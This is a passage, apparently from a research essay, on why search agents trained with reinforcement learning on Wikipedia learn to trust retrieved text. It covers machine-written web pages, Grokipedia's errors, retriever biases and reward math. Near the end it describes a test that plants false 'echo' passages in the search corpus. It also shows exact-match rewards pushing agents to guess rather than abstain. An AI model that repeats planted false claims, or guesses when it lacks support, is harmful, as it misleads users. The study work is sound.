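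A web page's age is hard to judge because pages often don't state it. The Pew Research Center, which published the count by Bestvater and colleagues, reports that only about 10% to 15% of the pages in a crawl had a publication date in their code. He and Govindan point out that some publishers may also give false dates. An agent can't rely on a site's age either. Of the mostly machine-written sites that He and Govindan found through Bing, 67.6% had pages in the Internet Archive from before 2023. One address belonged to a nonprofit, the Center for Governmental Studies, in 1997 and later hosted generic posts on subjects from the weather to tattoos.

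How often web pages contradict each other is harder to measure. The web studies above counted pages and sites, so they provide no rate to compare with Wikipedia's. Any figure for the web would depend heavily on the questions, since pages disagree more about the best mattress than about the boiling point of water.

### Health answers with and without search

Dong and colleagues also tested whether search results change what a model tells its users. They had GPT-5-mini write 1,000 yes-or-no questions about health, and Qwen3-8B, a small model, answered each one once without any tools and once with Google results. Its answer changed on 46 questions. The researchers read these cases and found that in most of them the model had become more willing to accept a risky or unverified treatment, often after reading sources such as blogs about personal experiences.

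They deliberately chose obscure questions without a settled answer, which are more likely to lead to poor pages, so the rate would probably be lower for ordinary health questions. A model's answer to a borderline question can also vary between attempts, so some of the 46 changes may have had nothing to do with search. The direction of the changes is more worrying than their number, because random variation should not favour risky treatments. Qwen3-8B is a general-purpose model, so training with a copy of Wikipedia can't explain its behaviour here.

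### Machine-written encyclopedias

Of these pages, Grokipedia's look most like the text search agents read in training. Each covers one subject, has a neutral-looking layout and cites sources. They also carry the label "fact-checked by Grok".

The best account of Grokipedia's errors is *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia is littered with mistakes* (Adair, 2026), in which the founder of the fact-checking site PolitiFact, who now teaches journalism, checks what Grokipedia says about him. He found 32 errors in its 5,600-word article about him, seven of which seemed to be pure invention. Wikipedia's 700-word article about him had none. A second Grokipedia article confuses him with a baseball coach of the same name who died in 2002, and so gives him a 19-year career in the minor leagues. One person's check of articles about himself can't give an error rate for the whole site. Adair also found that Grokipedia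 contains details and context that Wikipedia lacks.

The merged article would pass the one kind of check that an agent does learn from training on Wikipedia, which is whether a passage is about the right person. An agent looking for Bill Adair the journalist might check that a passage mentions PolitiFact and his Pulitzer Prize. The merged article mentions both, so the agent would have good reason to think it had found the right man, and would then read that he once managed the Chicago White Sox.

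The evidence on Grokipedia's sources covers far more articles. Triedman and Mantzarlis used a list in which Wikipedia's editors rate the reliability of often-discussed sites. They found that 5.4% of Grokipedia's citations went to sites rated "generally unreliable", compared with 2.9% of Wikipedia's. They also found that 5.5% of Grokipedia's articles cited at least one site on the editors' blacklist, compared with 0.6% of Wikipedia's. Wikipedia could be expected to do better on its own editors' list, and Triedman works part-time as a contractor for Wikimedia Enterprise. However, Wikipedia also did better on a separate set of ratings that combines the judgments of outside experts. Highly rated sites received 27.4% of Wikipedia's citations and 21.3% of Grokipedia's.

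Studies differ on whether Wikipedia or Grokipedia relies more on scholarly sources. *Epistemic Substitution* (2025) compared 1,000 articles from each and found that the scholarly share of citations was about 2.7 times as high on Wikipedia. Triedman and Mantzarlis counted 19 academic sites among Grokipedia's 100 most-cited sites and two among Wikipedia's. Both findings can be true because a list of the top 100 sites leaves out most citations, but the share of all citations better measures what the articles rely on.

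Some chatbots cite Grokipedia. In January 2026 the Guardian asked ChatGPT, then running GPT-5.2, more than a dozen questions, and the answers cited Grokipedia nine times. According to The Indian Express' *ChatGPT cites Elon Musk’s Grokipedia as source multiple times*, one answer repeated a debunked claim about the historian Richard Evans and his work as an expert witness. Anthropic's Claude also cited the site, on subjects such as petroleum production and Scottish ales. OpenAI replied that its search draws on a broad range of public sources, filters out links associated with severe harms and shows users which sources it used.

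Only marketing companies have estimated how often ChatGPT cites Grokipedia, and their estimates differ widely. Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia begins surfacing in AI citations, raising accuracy concerns* reports that Ahrefs found Grokipedia cited in 263,000 of ChatGPT's responses to 13.6 million prompts, or 1.9%. Profound put it at 0.01% to 0.02% of ChatGPT's daily citations. To compare the two, the Ahrefs figure has to be converted from responses to citations. Allaham and Diakopoulos found that ChatGPT cites about 15 sources per response, so the Ahrefs count comes to about 0.13% of citations, roughly ten times Profound's figure.

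### When the web looks like Wikipedia

For many factual questions, the web pages an agent reads closely resemble its training text, and some are from Wikipedia. In the Ahrefs sample, English Wikipedia appeared in about 2.9 million responses, or 21%, eleven times as many as Grokipedia. Everything-PR's *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) reports a different Ahrefs count, in which AI services cited Wikipedia 24.9 million times and Grokipedia 356,200 times.

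Allaham and Diakopoulos also found that Wikipedia was the most-cited site across the four AI search services. Government sites received 33.0% of the citations to the 25 most-cited sites, and academic publishers and similar sites received 14.6%. But those 25 sites received only 23.8% of all citations, which puts Wikipedia's share of the total at about 3.6%. The rest went to thousands of other sites, and 59.1% of all sites appeared only once. Of the machine-written pages, 97.1% came from outside the top 25.

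The wider web shows the same pattern. Visokay and colleagues ranked sites by how many important sites link to them, and found machine-written text on 11.6% of pages in the most central group and 27.5% in the least central. The most central group has a few hundred sites, such as those of Wikimedia and the European Union, and the least central is mostly small businesses, local organisations and personal sites. Bestvater and colleagues found machine-written text on about 1% of pages at American university and government addresses and about 10% of .com pages.

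Web search results probably differ little from Wikipedia for questions with a settled answer about a well-known subject, such as the year of a treaty or the name of a minister. Many questions in Natural Questions and HotpotQA are of this kind. An agent that scores well on them with live Google results may have read mostly Wikipedia and other established sites, so its score is weak evidence of how it handles unreliable ones.

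The difference is larger for how-to questions, where nearly half of the Bing searches had a mostly machine-written site in the top ten. It is also larger for elections, if NewsGuard's audit is reliable. It is probably larger still for product recommendations, since almost everyone who writes about a product has some interest in selling it or a competing product.

A good reputation on popular topics does not guarantee reliability on obscure ones. In the Guardian's tests, ChatGPT did not cite Grokipedia when asked to repeat well-known falsehoods about the January 6 attack on the US Capitol. It did cite the site on less familiar matters, such as the Iranian government's links to the phone company MTN-Irancell, and made stronger claims than Wikipedia does. An agent may find few other pages on such subjects to check the claims against.

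## What the retriever shows the agent and what it leaves out

An agent needs clues about where text came from to tell a careful web page from a careless one. It gets almost none while training on Wikipedia, because each search returns little more than titles and blocks of text.

### From query to pasted passage

Jin and colleagues printed several rollouts of a trained Search-R1 agent. In one, the agent had to find who won the season of the television contest *The Rap Game* in which a contestant cited the British rapper Lady Leshurr as an influence. The first search returned a passage that puts this contestant, Nia Kay, in season 2. The agent then searched for "winner of The Rap Game season 2".

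The retriever turns this query into a vector. In the set-up of Huang, Hou and colleagues, which also uses a version of E5, each vector has 768 numbers and a length of 1. The program compares the query's vector q with a passage's vector d by multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding up the products:

score = q₁d₁ + q₂d₂ + … + q₇₆₈d₇₆₈

The score is at most 1, and it is higher when the two vectors point in more similar directions. The program computes it for every passage in the collection, which for 29 million passages means about 22 billion multiplications per query. It then returns the three passages with the highest scores.

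This calculation does not measure whether a passage is true. If one passage gave Britney Spears's birthplace as McComb, Mississippi, and another named a different town, both would probably score about the same for a query about where she was born.

In Search-R1, the program pastes each passage into the agent's context as the word "Doc", a rank number, the title of the Wikipedia article and the text. The retrieved text can take up at most 500 tokens, roughly the length of three passages. For the *Rap Game* query, the printed passage, titled "Chandra Davis", describes a model who won the second season of *Flavor of Love*, a different show. The agent took her for the winner of *The Rap Game* and answered "London Charles", another name she uses, instead of the reference answer, Mani.

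Blocks can also start mid-sentence. A passage about Garajonay National Park in the Canary Islands opens with "decided to take their own lives", the end of a sentence that begins in another block. The article's introduction follows, with empty brackets after the park's name where corpus preparation removed something.

### The missing provenance

The pasted text has no web address, site name, author or date, and Wikipedia's footnote numbers are missing. The only hints of its age are in the prose, as when the article on the businessman John W. Henry gives his estimated wealth "as of July 2017". The agent doesn't see the retriever's scores either. The example search server in the documentation for verl, an open-source library for this kind of training, returns a score with each document, but the rollouts that Jin and colleagues printed contain no scores. This matters less, since a score would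 only help the agent judge whether a passage is on topic.

The agent also rarely sees two independent descriptions of the same thing, because Wikipedia normally has one article on each subject.

Web search tools for agents usually supply more than the retriever used in training. *Web Search*, the documentation of one such tool, describes Google results with snippets and, when available, publication dates. The table compares a typical result of this kind with a training passage.

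| | Passage in Search-R1 | Typical web search result |
|---|---|---|
| Title | Wikipedia article | web page |
| Text | block of 100 words | short snippet, often with the option to open the page |
| Web address | no | yes |
| Author | no | sometimes, on the page itself |
| Date | no | sometimes |
| Other accounts of the subject | rarely | usually, from other sites |

A model can't learn from reward how to use a clue that never appears in training. Suppose the chance that an agent believes a passage is σ(a + bc), where σ turns any number into a probability, a is the agent's general readiness to believe, c is 1 if the passage comes from a shop's website and 0 otherwise, and b is how much c affects its belief. When training rewards a belief, it adjusts both a and b, but the adjustment to b is the adjustment to a multiplied by c. If the agent never reads a shop's website during training, c is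 always 0 and b never changes.

Suppose a starts at 0 and b at −2. The agent then believes 50% of encyclopedia passages and 12% of passages from shops. If training on reliable text raises a to 3 and leaves b unchanged, the agent will believe 95% of encyclopedia passages and 73% of passages from shops, even though it read no shop websites during that training.

These numbers are invented, and a real agent has billions of weights that each serve many purposes, so training on Wikipedia could also shift b in either direction. Language models also read a great deal of the web in their earlier training and have probably picked up some sense of which sites are reliable. Search training on Wikipedia gives them no reason to use that sense, but doesn't necessarily erase it.

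The title, by contrast, varies from passage to passage and helps the agent earn reward. An agent that had paid attention to the title "Chandra Davis" and to the name of the show in the text could have avoided the mistake about *The Rap Game*.

Agents often see the richer format only after training. RLinf's *Tool Setup*, which documents the search tools for an agent called WideSeek-R1, says that training typically uses a local collection, while one of the evaluations uses live web search. Even in a live test, the agent may not see the clues. When Song and colleagues connected R1-Searcher to Google, they had another model, GPT-4o-mini, summarise the pages first because they were too long. The agent scored 18.2% higher on a set of questions called Bamboogle than it did with the local Wikipedia. This is good evidence that it can use information from the web, but little evidence of how it would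 treat the pages themselves, because a summary can make a sales page read much like an encyclopedia article.

### A search engine with one encyclopedia in it

Jin and colleagues tell the agent in their prompt that it "can call a search engine", which will return "the top searched results". The prompt doesn't mention Wikipedia or the year 2018. Huang, Hou and colleagues describe their tool with the sentence "Searches the web for relevant information based on the given query", but it searches only the 2019 copy of Wikipedia. They acknowledge the mismatch in their appendix, where they call the wording generic. They used the same description in training and in all their tests.

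Telling the agent that its tool "searches the web" might teach it that web search is reliable. Those words are in its context whenever it earns reward for believing a passage, so some of the trust it learns may depend on them. In the model above, a clue present in every rollout has c = 1, so training adjusts its weight exactly as much as the general readiness to believe. A company that later connects the agent to a real web search tool will probably describe the tool in similar words.

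This is an inference, and there is a reasonable case against it. The agent can probably tell that it is reading Wikipedia, because the passages have an encyclopedia's tone and titles such as "Captain Marvel (DC Comics)" follow Wikipedia's way of separating subjects that share a name. It may therefore learn to trust text that looks like this, whatever the prompt calls the tool, and remain wary of a page full of discount codes.

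Researchers could settle the question by training two agents that differ only in the tool's description, one accurate and one generic, and giving both the same false web pages. Neither Jin and colleagues nor Huang, Hou and colleagues ran such a test. It would take little compute, since each training run of Huang, Hou and colleagues took 28 to 31 hours on two GPUs. Until someone runs it, describing the tool accurately seems the safer choice and takes no extra work.

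### Doubting relevance and doubting truth

An agent can reject a passage because it is irrelevant, or because it is relevant but false. The passage about Chandra Davis is irrelevant, though every word of it may be true. An agent can judge relevance just by comparing the passage with the question, but to judge truth it needs something from outside the passage, such as a second source, its own memory or some knowledge of who published the text.

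An agent trained on Wikipedia gets a lot of practice with irrelevant passages. Huang, Hou and colleagues tested their baseline agent, trained only on an outcome reward, on 1,200 questions for which they had listed the Wikipedia passages containing the evidence. The agent's searches found none of the evidence on 616 of the questions (51%) and all of it on only 142 (12%). These figures probably exaggerate how often it read useless text, because the count ignores unlisted passages that state the same fact, and most of the questions require several linked facts. Still, an agent that copies an answer from whatever its searches return will often be wrong and get no reward.

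Training doesn't always produce the skill, since the *Rap Game* answer came from a fully trained agent. In the run with five passages per search, the reward rose fastest over the first 200 steps, then declined and became unstable. Jin and colleagues suspect that irrelevant text did harm in that run.

An agent asked for Britney Spears's birthplace might find a fan site that gives it as Kentwood, Louisiana, where she grew up but was not born. The page would pass every check the agent has practised, since it is about the right singer, answers the question and names a plausible town. The agent rarely sees a passage like this when training on Wikipedia, because the reference answers come from Wikipedia too.

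An agent that learns to search again when it is unsure of its answer might also do so when it is unsure of a source. On the open web, a second search has some chance of finding a page that contradicts the fan site. But the extra searches in the printed rollouts mostly look for missing facts. In one that resembles a second check, the agent searched for Chris Jericho's profession after it had already written that he was a wrestler and a musician. The printed result was another block of the same Wikipedia article, which could help the agent catch a misreading but not an error in the article.

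### How dense retrievers choose between similar texts

The agent can only question passages that the retriever returns, and the retriever favors some passages for reasons unrelated to accuracy. Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) measured some of these biases in *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, using pairs of documents built from Wikipedia text. The two documents in each pair differed in one respect, and the researchers compared the scores that a retriever gave them for the same question, using 250 questions per test.

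The retrievers tended to score short documents higher. For a question about "Lost Verizon", an episode of *The Simpsons*, a single sentence with the answer scored higher than the same sentence followed by a plot summary. Documents also scored higher when they gave the answer at the beginning, repeated the name in the question, or spelled it the same way. For a question about "Seyhun", a text that used "Seyhun" scored higher than the same text with "Houshang Seyhoun".

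Fayyaz and colleagues then combined these preferences. For a question about the publisher of the video game *Assassin's Creed Unity*, one document repeated the game's name and added only that its reviews were mixed. The other named the publisher, but in the middle of sentences about a town in Nigeria. In tests like this, even the best retrievers chose the document with the answer less than 10% of the time. A language model given the documents the retrievers preferred did 34% worse than one given no documents.

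The combined test is deliberately extreme, since few real pages contain an answer within a description of a Nigerian town. The study covered the Dragon, Contriever, RetroMAE and COCO-DR retrievers, but not E5 or BGE, which Search-R1 and R1-Searcher use. It shows that such preferences are common among dense retrievers, but not how strong they are in E5 and BGE.

These preferences are probably fairly harmless when the retriever searches only copies of Wikipedia. Nearly all the passages are 100 words long, so the preference for short text has little effect, and the worst likely outcome is that the retriever returns an irrelevant passage. If the collection also contained ordinary web pages, the same preferences would favour the kind of page that content farms deliberately write, which answers in a sentence, repeats the key phrase and copies the wording of common questions.

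Retrievers can also favour machine-written text. In *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026) tested 13 retrievers, including E5 and BGE, on 14 collections that pair human-written passages with machine-written versions meant to preserve their content. They weighted each of the top five results for a query by 1/log₂(1 + i), where i is its rank, so that higher-ranked passages count for more. They then subtracted the machine-written share of the total weight from the human-written share. If machine-written passages take the first two places and human-written ones the other three, the result is about −0.11, a slight preference for machine text.

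The clearest pattern was in five retrievers trained on examples of relevant and irrelevant passages. All five favored machine-written text on all 14 collections, though a few of the differences were not statistically reliable. To test whether this training was the cause, Huang, Bi and colleagues took three retrievers that had not had it and trained them on MS MARCO, a large set of web search queries with passages labelled as relevant. All three shifted toward machine-written text, and Contriever's score on MS MARCO itself fell from 0.280 to 0.012.

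Their explanation is that passages labelled as relevant tend to be more fluent than the rest, and machine-written text does too, so a retriever that learns to use fluency as a sign of relevance will favour both. The before-and-after comparison is strong evidence that the training matters. The evidence that fluency is the reason is weaker, because the retrievers' scores had a correlation of only −0.02 to −0.03 with a measure that gives less fluent text a higher number.

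E5 favoured human-written text on Natural Questions (0.153) and HotpotQA (0.078), the two sets that Search-R1 trains on. It favoured machine-written text on MS MARCO (−0.036), a set of financial questions (−0.116) and a set of arguments about controversial topics (−0.185). The four collections where E5 reliably favoured human writing all draw on Wikipedia, and the three where it reliably favoured machine writing do not. With so few collections this could be a coincidence, but it is a reason not to assume that the retriever behaves the same way on web pages as on Wikipedia. BGE leaned toward machine-written text on Natural Questions (−0.078) and toward human-written text on HotpotQA (0.061).

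These measurements apply when a company lets an agent search its own documents with a dense retriever, but they don't apply directly to agents that use Google or Bing, which have their own ranking systems. They also apply when researchers add unreliable pages to a training corpus or a test. In such a test, a false passage can mislead the agent only if the retriever ranks it among the top few, so two research groups could add the same false passages to the same corpus and get different results because one used E5 and the other BGE.

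## What rewarding correct answers teaches about trust

When the retriever returns a passage that answers the question, the agent can adopt that answer, give one from memory, or search again. With an outcome reward, the agent learns which to do only from the score of its final answer. A simple probability calculation shows which choice scores best on Wikipedia, and why this training gives the agent little reason to behave differently on less reliable pages.

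### When it pays to believe a passage

During training, an answer counts as right if it matches the reference answer, whether or not it is true. Let q be the chance that a passage's answer is right, and p the chance that the answer in the agent's memory is right. An exact-match reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the average reward is q for adopting the passage's answer and p for answering from memory. Adopting the passage's answer therefore gives a higher average reward whenever q is greater than p.

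The choice matters only when the passage and the agent's memory disagree. If their errors are independent, only the passage is right with probability q(1 − p), and only memory is right with probability p(1 − q). The first probability is larger when q − pq > p − pq, which again means q > p.

For the models in these experiments, p, the chance of answering correctly from memory, is low. Jin and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-7B answered 13.4% of the Natural Questions test and 18.3% of HotpotQA correctly without searching. After reinforcement learning without a search engine, it answered 29.7% and 24.2%. The model probably knew somewhat more than these strict scores show, but if p is around 0.3, it gets more reward on average by believing a source that is right only 40% of the time. The 14-billion-parameter version, trained the same way, reached 36.9% and 30.6%, so larger models have slightly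 less reason to believe what they read.

These are averages, and a model answers some questions much more reliably than others. An agent that could estimate how likely its own answer is to be right would compare that probability with q on each question. If passages are right 97% of the time, it should reject a passage's answer only when that probability is above 97%.

The reward also favours believing every passage over believing most of them. Suppose the agent adopts the passage's answer with probability t and otherwise answers from memory. Its average reward is

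tq + (1 − t)p = p + t(q − p).

If q is greater than p, this rises with t up to t = 1, so the best default trust on such a corpus is 100%, even though 3% of the passages are wrong.

Calibrated trust can be written as a condition on the agent's behaviour:

chance of adopting a claim, given the cues = chance that the claim is true, given the cues.

The cues are whatever the agent can see about a passage, such as its site, date or tone. An agent that met this condition exactly would believe 30% of the claims on pages that are right 30% of the time. The exact-match reward doesn't encourage this. If passages are right with probability q = 0.97, and the agent is right with probability p = 0.4 when it rejects them, adopting 97% of their answers earns 0.953 on average, slightly less than the 0.97 from adopting all of them. To answer well, the agent only has to believe passages whose cues put their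 chance of being right above p and reject the rest. It still needs a good estimate of that chance for each kind of page, but the cues on Wikipedia hardly vary, so one high estimate works for every page.

### Three policies with the same score in training

The following example is invented. In training, every passage that answers the question has a 97% chance of being right. On the web, half of such passages come from good sources, which are right 95% of the time, and half from poor ones, which are right 30% of the time. The agent's memory is right 40% of the time in both settings.

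An agent that always adopts the passage's answer scores 0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 30% = 62.5% on the web. If it answers from memory whenever the source is poor, it scores 0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 40% = 67.5%. If it keeps searching until it finds a good source, it scores 95%.

| Policy | Score in training | Score on the web |
|---|---|---|
| Always adopt the passage's answer | 97% | 62.5% |
| Use memory when the source is poor | 97% | 67.5% |
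| Search on until a good source appears | 97% | 95% |

All three policies score 97% in training because there are no poor sources there. The second and third policies therefore behave the same as the first, and the reward doesn't favor any of them. The agent's habits from before the search training, and any side effects of that training, determine which policy it follows on the web.

Training does rule out general distrust, since an agent that ignored every passage and answered from memory would score only 40%.

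The 95% figure applies if the agent can recognise a good source and search without limit. Search-R1 allows four actions, and one must be the answer, which leaves three searches. If each search has a 50% chance of finding a good source and the agent falls back on memory after three failures, it scores 0.875 × 95% + 0.125 × 40%, or about 88%. The true figure would probably be lower, because a second query often returns pages similar to those from the first.

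The agent's gain from falling back on memory depends on how often that memory is right. If it were right only 30% of the time, the first two policies would tie on the web as well. For a model with as little knowledge as Qwen2.5-7B, most of the possible improvement comes from searching further.

### Why a group of successes teaches nothing

When every attempt at a question succeeds, GRPO gives each one an advantage of zero, so the group adds nothing to the gradient used to update the model's weights. *DAPO* (2025), which describes a reinforcement-learning system for language models, reports that such groups became more common as training went on.

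Ellison, Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *Where Groups Split*, give the probability that all G attempts at a question receive the same reward when each succeeds independently with probability s:

s^G + (1 − s)^G.

Jin and colleagues used groups of five in their GRPO runs. With s = 0.97, as in the example, all five attempts would succeed or all five would fail in about 86% of groups. The share is higher if failures cluster on particular questions. If all five attempts find the same wrong passage and believe it, they all fail, and the model learns nothing from that group either.

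Real search agents fail far more often than this. The main Search-R1 agent scored 48.0% on Natural Questions and 43.3% on HotpotQA, so many groups contain both successes and failures. Some of these mixed groups raise trust. Suppose four rollouts adopt the answer in a correct passage and the fifth gives a wrong answer from memory. The four get an advantage of +0.5 each and the fifth gets −2, so training pushes the model away from preferring its memory. Trust can also rise when every rollout that found a passage believed it and the others found nothing and failed. GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same credit, so it rewards the successful rollouts for believing the passage as well as for finding it.

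The effect shrinks as the model becomes more trusting. If the model believes a passage with probability σ(a), as in the previous section's simple model, each rewarded instance of belief raises a in proportion to 1 − σ(a). The increase is a tenth as large for a model that starts out believing 95% of passages as for one that starts at 50%. Search training on Wikipedia may therefore raise a sceptical base model's trust considerably but barely change a credulous one's.

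The loss also includes a KL term, a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) observes that when all the rewards in a group are equal, only this term acts on the group. Search-R1 gives it a small weight of 0.001, and Song and colleagues set it to zero for their Qwen model.

The zero-gradient argument is exact only for GRPO, but the main Search-R1 agent used PPO. Once PPO's reward-predicting model predicts a 97% success rate for rollouts with an answering passage in view, a success has an advantage of only 0.03. Early in training, before the predictions are accurate, PPO can reinforce belief more strongly.

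R1-Searcher used a third algorithm, Reinforce++, which usually compares each reward with the average for the whole training batch. When every attempt at a question succeeds, those attempts score above average, so training reinforces what they did, including trusting the passages. The same training data could therefore raise trust by different amounts depending on the algorithm, though none of these papers measured this.

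Some methods discard groups of sampled answers that provide no training signal. *DSPO* (2025), a training method for search agents, keeps only groups with both successes and failures. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) points out that a question may be important even if its sampled answers are all right or all wrong. Teaching an agent when to trust a passage would require groups in which believing the passage sometimes leads to a wrong answer. Drawing more samples from a clean corpus seldom produces such groups.

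### Payment for searching and reward for guessing

Comparing q and p assumes that the agent has retrieved a passage. The first stage of R1-Searcher makes this more likely by rewarding the agent for searching. It doesn't directly reward trust in the results, since an agent that searched and ignored them would get the same 0.5. But by the time the second stage rewards correct answers, the agent already has passages to take them from. The Llama model needed the first stage because if a model never searches, training has no successful searches to reinforce.

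Song and colleagues also compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate good rollouts. They asked both kinds of agent when the last king from Britain's House of Hanover died. The fine-tuned agent wrongly recalled that the last king was George III, searched only for the date of his death, and answered 29 January 1820. The agent trained with reinforcement learning first searched for the last king, found William IV, and gave the correct date, 20 June 1837. This is one chosen example, but Song and colleagues report that imitation generally left the model more dependent on its own knowledge.

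Exact-match scoring also rewards answering from memory. A correct guess earns the same reward of 1 as an answer supported by evidence, including on training questions whose documents were missing from the 2018 copy of Wikipedia. The agent therefore has an incentive to guess when a search returns nothing useful.

These pressures mostly apply in different situations, so they needn't cancel out. Training can produce an agent that accepts any passage that seems to answer the question and guesses from memory when it finds none.

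### A key, a hammer and a locked chest

The argument so far predicts that reinforcement learning moves an agent toward whichever choice earns more, if the agent ever tries it. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) tested both parts of this prediction in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, using a setting where they could calculate the best choice exactly.

Their agents play a text game in which an obstacle, such as a locked chest, blocks the exit from a room. Two tools lie beside it, such as a key and a hammer. In the normal version of the game, the key works 80% of the time and the hammer never does. In the changed version, the key never works and the hammer always does. A failed attempt produces only the word "nothing", so the player can't tell whether the key failed by chance or the game has changed.

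If 5% of locks have changed, the probability that this one has changed after k failures of the key is

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2^k).

This gives a probability of 21% after one failure, 57% after two and 87% after three. With one attempt left, the hammer is the better choice once the probability passes about 44%. An ideal player therefore tries the key twice and then uses the hammer.

The researchers trained small language models from scratch on 9 million written games. A scripted player in those games switched tools with exactly the probability that the lock had changed, and the models learned to do much the same. They chose the hammer 22% of the time after one failure and 56% after two. The researchers then trained the models with GRPO, using a reward of 1 for leaving the room in time and 0 otherwise.

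Reinforcement learning made the models choose the better option more often, whether that was trying the key again or using the hammer. After one failure, when trying the key again is better, their use of the hammer fell from 22% to 10%. After two failures, it rose from 56% to 77%. For locks that change 30% of the time, a single failure is enough reason to switch, and use of the hammer after one failure rose from 67% to 84%. On new problems, training closed 74% to 95% of the gap in reward between the starting models and the best possible player.

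The models' choices moved away from the true probabilities as their rewards improved. The formula p + t(q − p) predicts this, because the models are rewarded for picking the more likely option, not for matching the odds.

The result changed when the written games rarely showed the switch from the key to the hammer. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues replaced most of the scripted players with one that kept trying the key until it was too late. When one in 23 decisions after two failures was a timely switch, 21 of 30 training runs learned to switch. When the rate was one in 232 or lower, none of 90 runs did. In those 90 runs, training kept rewarding the key, which reduced the small chance of choosing the hammer by a quarter to a half.

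Most runs learned to switch for all nine tested obstacles or for none. The best predictor of whether a run learned to switch was the expected number of groups in which at least one attempt would switch and win, which the researchers could estimate from the starting model before training. When they expected about 10 such groups over a whole run, one run in ten learned to switch. That share rose to half with about 35 groups and to nine in ten with about 80.

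The count also explains why the 90 runs failed. The behaviour was too rare to learn in the original amount of training. When the researchers gave the one-in-232 case four or eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs learned to switch.

### What carries over to search agents

The general pattern probably carries over to search agents, because it follows from how the algorithm assigns credit. If a base model sometimes follows a passage and sometimes its own memory, training on Wikipedia should make it follow the passage more often, since the passage is usually right. Training should also do little to develop habits that are rarely rewarded there, such as rejecting a false claim because of its source.

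Yang and colleagues found a similar obstacle in search agents. Untrained agents rarely kept searching after their first results repeated a false claim, so reinforcement learning had few such attempts to reward. The researchers therefore fine-tuned their own agent on examples of longer searches before starting reinforcement learning.

More training would probably not fix this on a clean corpus. Suppose the agent in the invented example rejects 1% of passages at random and answers from memory instead. A wrong passage turns up on 3% of questions, and memory is right 40% of the time. In groups of five, it would take about 59,000 questions to produce 35 groups in which rejecting a wrong passage leads to a correct answer. The agent would also reject correct passages about 32 times as often as wrong ones, and would usually lose reward when it did. Unlike the hammer, which was worth learning because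 it was the better choice after two failures, doubting a Wikipedia passage without any warning sign is the worse choice on average, so extra training would discourage it.

The puzzle models also switched tools on obstacles where they had not practised switching. In one run, the agent never tried the alternative tool on one of the obstacles during training, yet its chance of doing so rose by 93 percentage points. If search agents generalise in the same way, trust learned on encyclopedia passages could spread to shop pages. A habit of checking sources could spread too, if some other training taught one. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues suggest that the model uses one mechanism for all the obstacles, but they did not look for it.

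The numbers from the puzzle models should not carry over to search agents. The main puzzle models had 10.7 million parameters, about 1/650 as many as Qwen2.5-7B, and a vocabulary of 108 words. The researchers say the threshold of 35 groups is specific to their game and training recipe, and they didn't test PPO. A language model trained on much of the web may already discount dubious pages fairly often, which would give training more of that behavior to reinforce than it had in the puzzle models.

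The games also give quicker feedback than search does. A player sees at once that the key has failed, but a search agent that believes a false passage usually gets no sign of the mistake before it answers. Even then, the final score does not show which passage caused the mistake.

Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues also tried the game on OLMo-3-7B, a model closer in size to these search agents. After one failure, the final version switched tools 95% of the time when it had a weak expectation about which tool works and 74% of the time when the expectation was strong. But it won only 60% of the ordinary games, mostly because it gave invalid replies, so they could not run the reinforcement learning on it. It is still unknown whether their findings hold at that size.

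### When an agent should decline to answer

An agent that doubts both the passage and its own memory could also decline to answer. Suppose the reward is 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −λ for a wrong answer. If the agent's best answer is right with probability r, answering earns on average

r − λ(1 − r) = r(1 + λ) − λ.

Abstaining gets a reward of 0, so answering has a higher expected reward only when r, the agent's chance of being right, is greater than λ/(1 + λ). Yang and colleagues prove this rule for agents that have found the evidence they need. The agent should answer if r is above about 9% when λ = 0.1, 50% when λ = 1, and 90% when λ = 9.

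Exact match gives 0 for both a wrong answer and abstaining, so λ = 0 and the threshold is zero. Any guess with some chance of being right then has a higher expected reward than abstaining. The F1 reward in R1-Searcher has the same flaw, because a refusal shares no words with the reference answer and scores 0. Yang and colleagues found that abstention fell sharply during exact-match training.

A penalty for wrong answers helps only if abstaining avoids it. Song and colleagues tried an exact-match reward of 1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else. A refusal doesn't match the reference, so it also scores −1, and the confidence threshold for answering remains zero.

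GRPO can also cancel the effect of the penalty's size, λ, when it divides advantages by the group's standard deviation. In a group of five where one rollout abstains and four answer wrongly, the standard deviation is proportional to λ, so the abstaining rollout gets an advantage of +2 and the others −0.5 whether λ is 0.1 or 1. Yang and colleagues found that with λ = 0.1, this version of GRPO made agents abstain on 61% to 79% of answerable questions within 50 training steps. They removed the division so that the penalty's size would matter.

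In the invented example, even a well-designed penalty gives the policies the same training reward. With λ = 1, each of the three earns 0.97 − 0.03 = 0.94 per question, and so does a policy that abstains whenever the source is poor. On the web, always adopting would earn 0.25 and abstaining on poor sources would earn 0.45. Training can favor abstaining on poor sources only if the agent encounters some while learning.

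## Trained agents and their base models when false passages are added

If the argument about rewards is right, search training on Wikipedia should raise a sceptical model's trust in retrieved text and barely change a credulous one's. Yang and colleagues ran the most direct before-and-after test by showing the same false passages to Search-R1 and to the Qwen2.5 model it started from.

### False claims in the training corpus

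The researchers ran the test in a rebuilt version of Search-R1's training environment. They took 1,114 questions from the parts of HotpotQA and MuSiQue set aside for testing, each with a known Wikipedia passage that states the answer. For each question, a language model wrote a short passage that stated a wrong answer without support. The researchers then added one, three or eight paraphrased copies of that passage to the collection that agents search, and left the true passage in place.

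One question asks when the person who hired William Flannery as an architect entered the publishing business. Flannery worked for William Randolph Hearst, and Hearst's Wikipedia article gives the year as 1887. The eight added passages give 1890. Search-R1 searched for "William Flannery architect for", received three of the false passages, and answered 1890 without looking up Hearst.

Yang and colleagues call such copies echoes because they repeat a claim without adding evidence for it. Their main measure, deference, is how often an agent switches to the false answer once the copies are added, counting only questions it answers correctly on the unaltered corpus. Abstaining or giving a different wrong answer does not count as deference.

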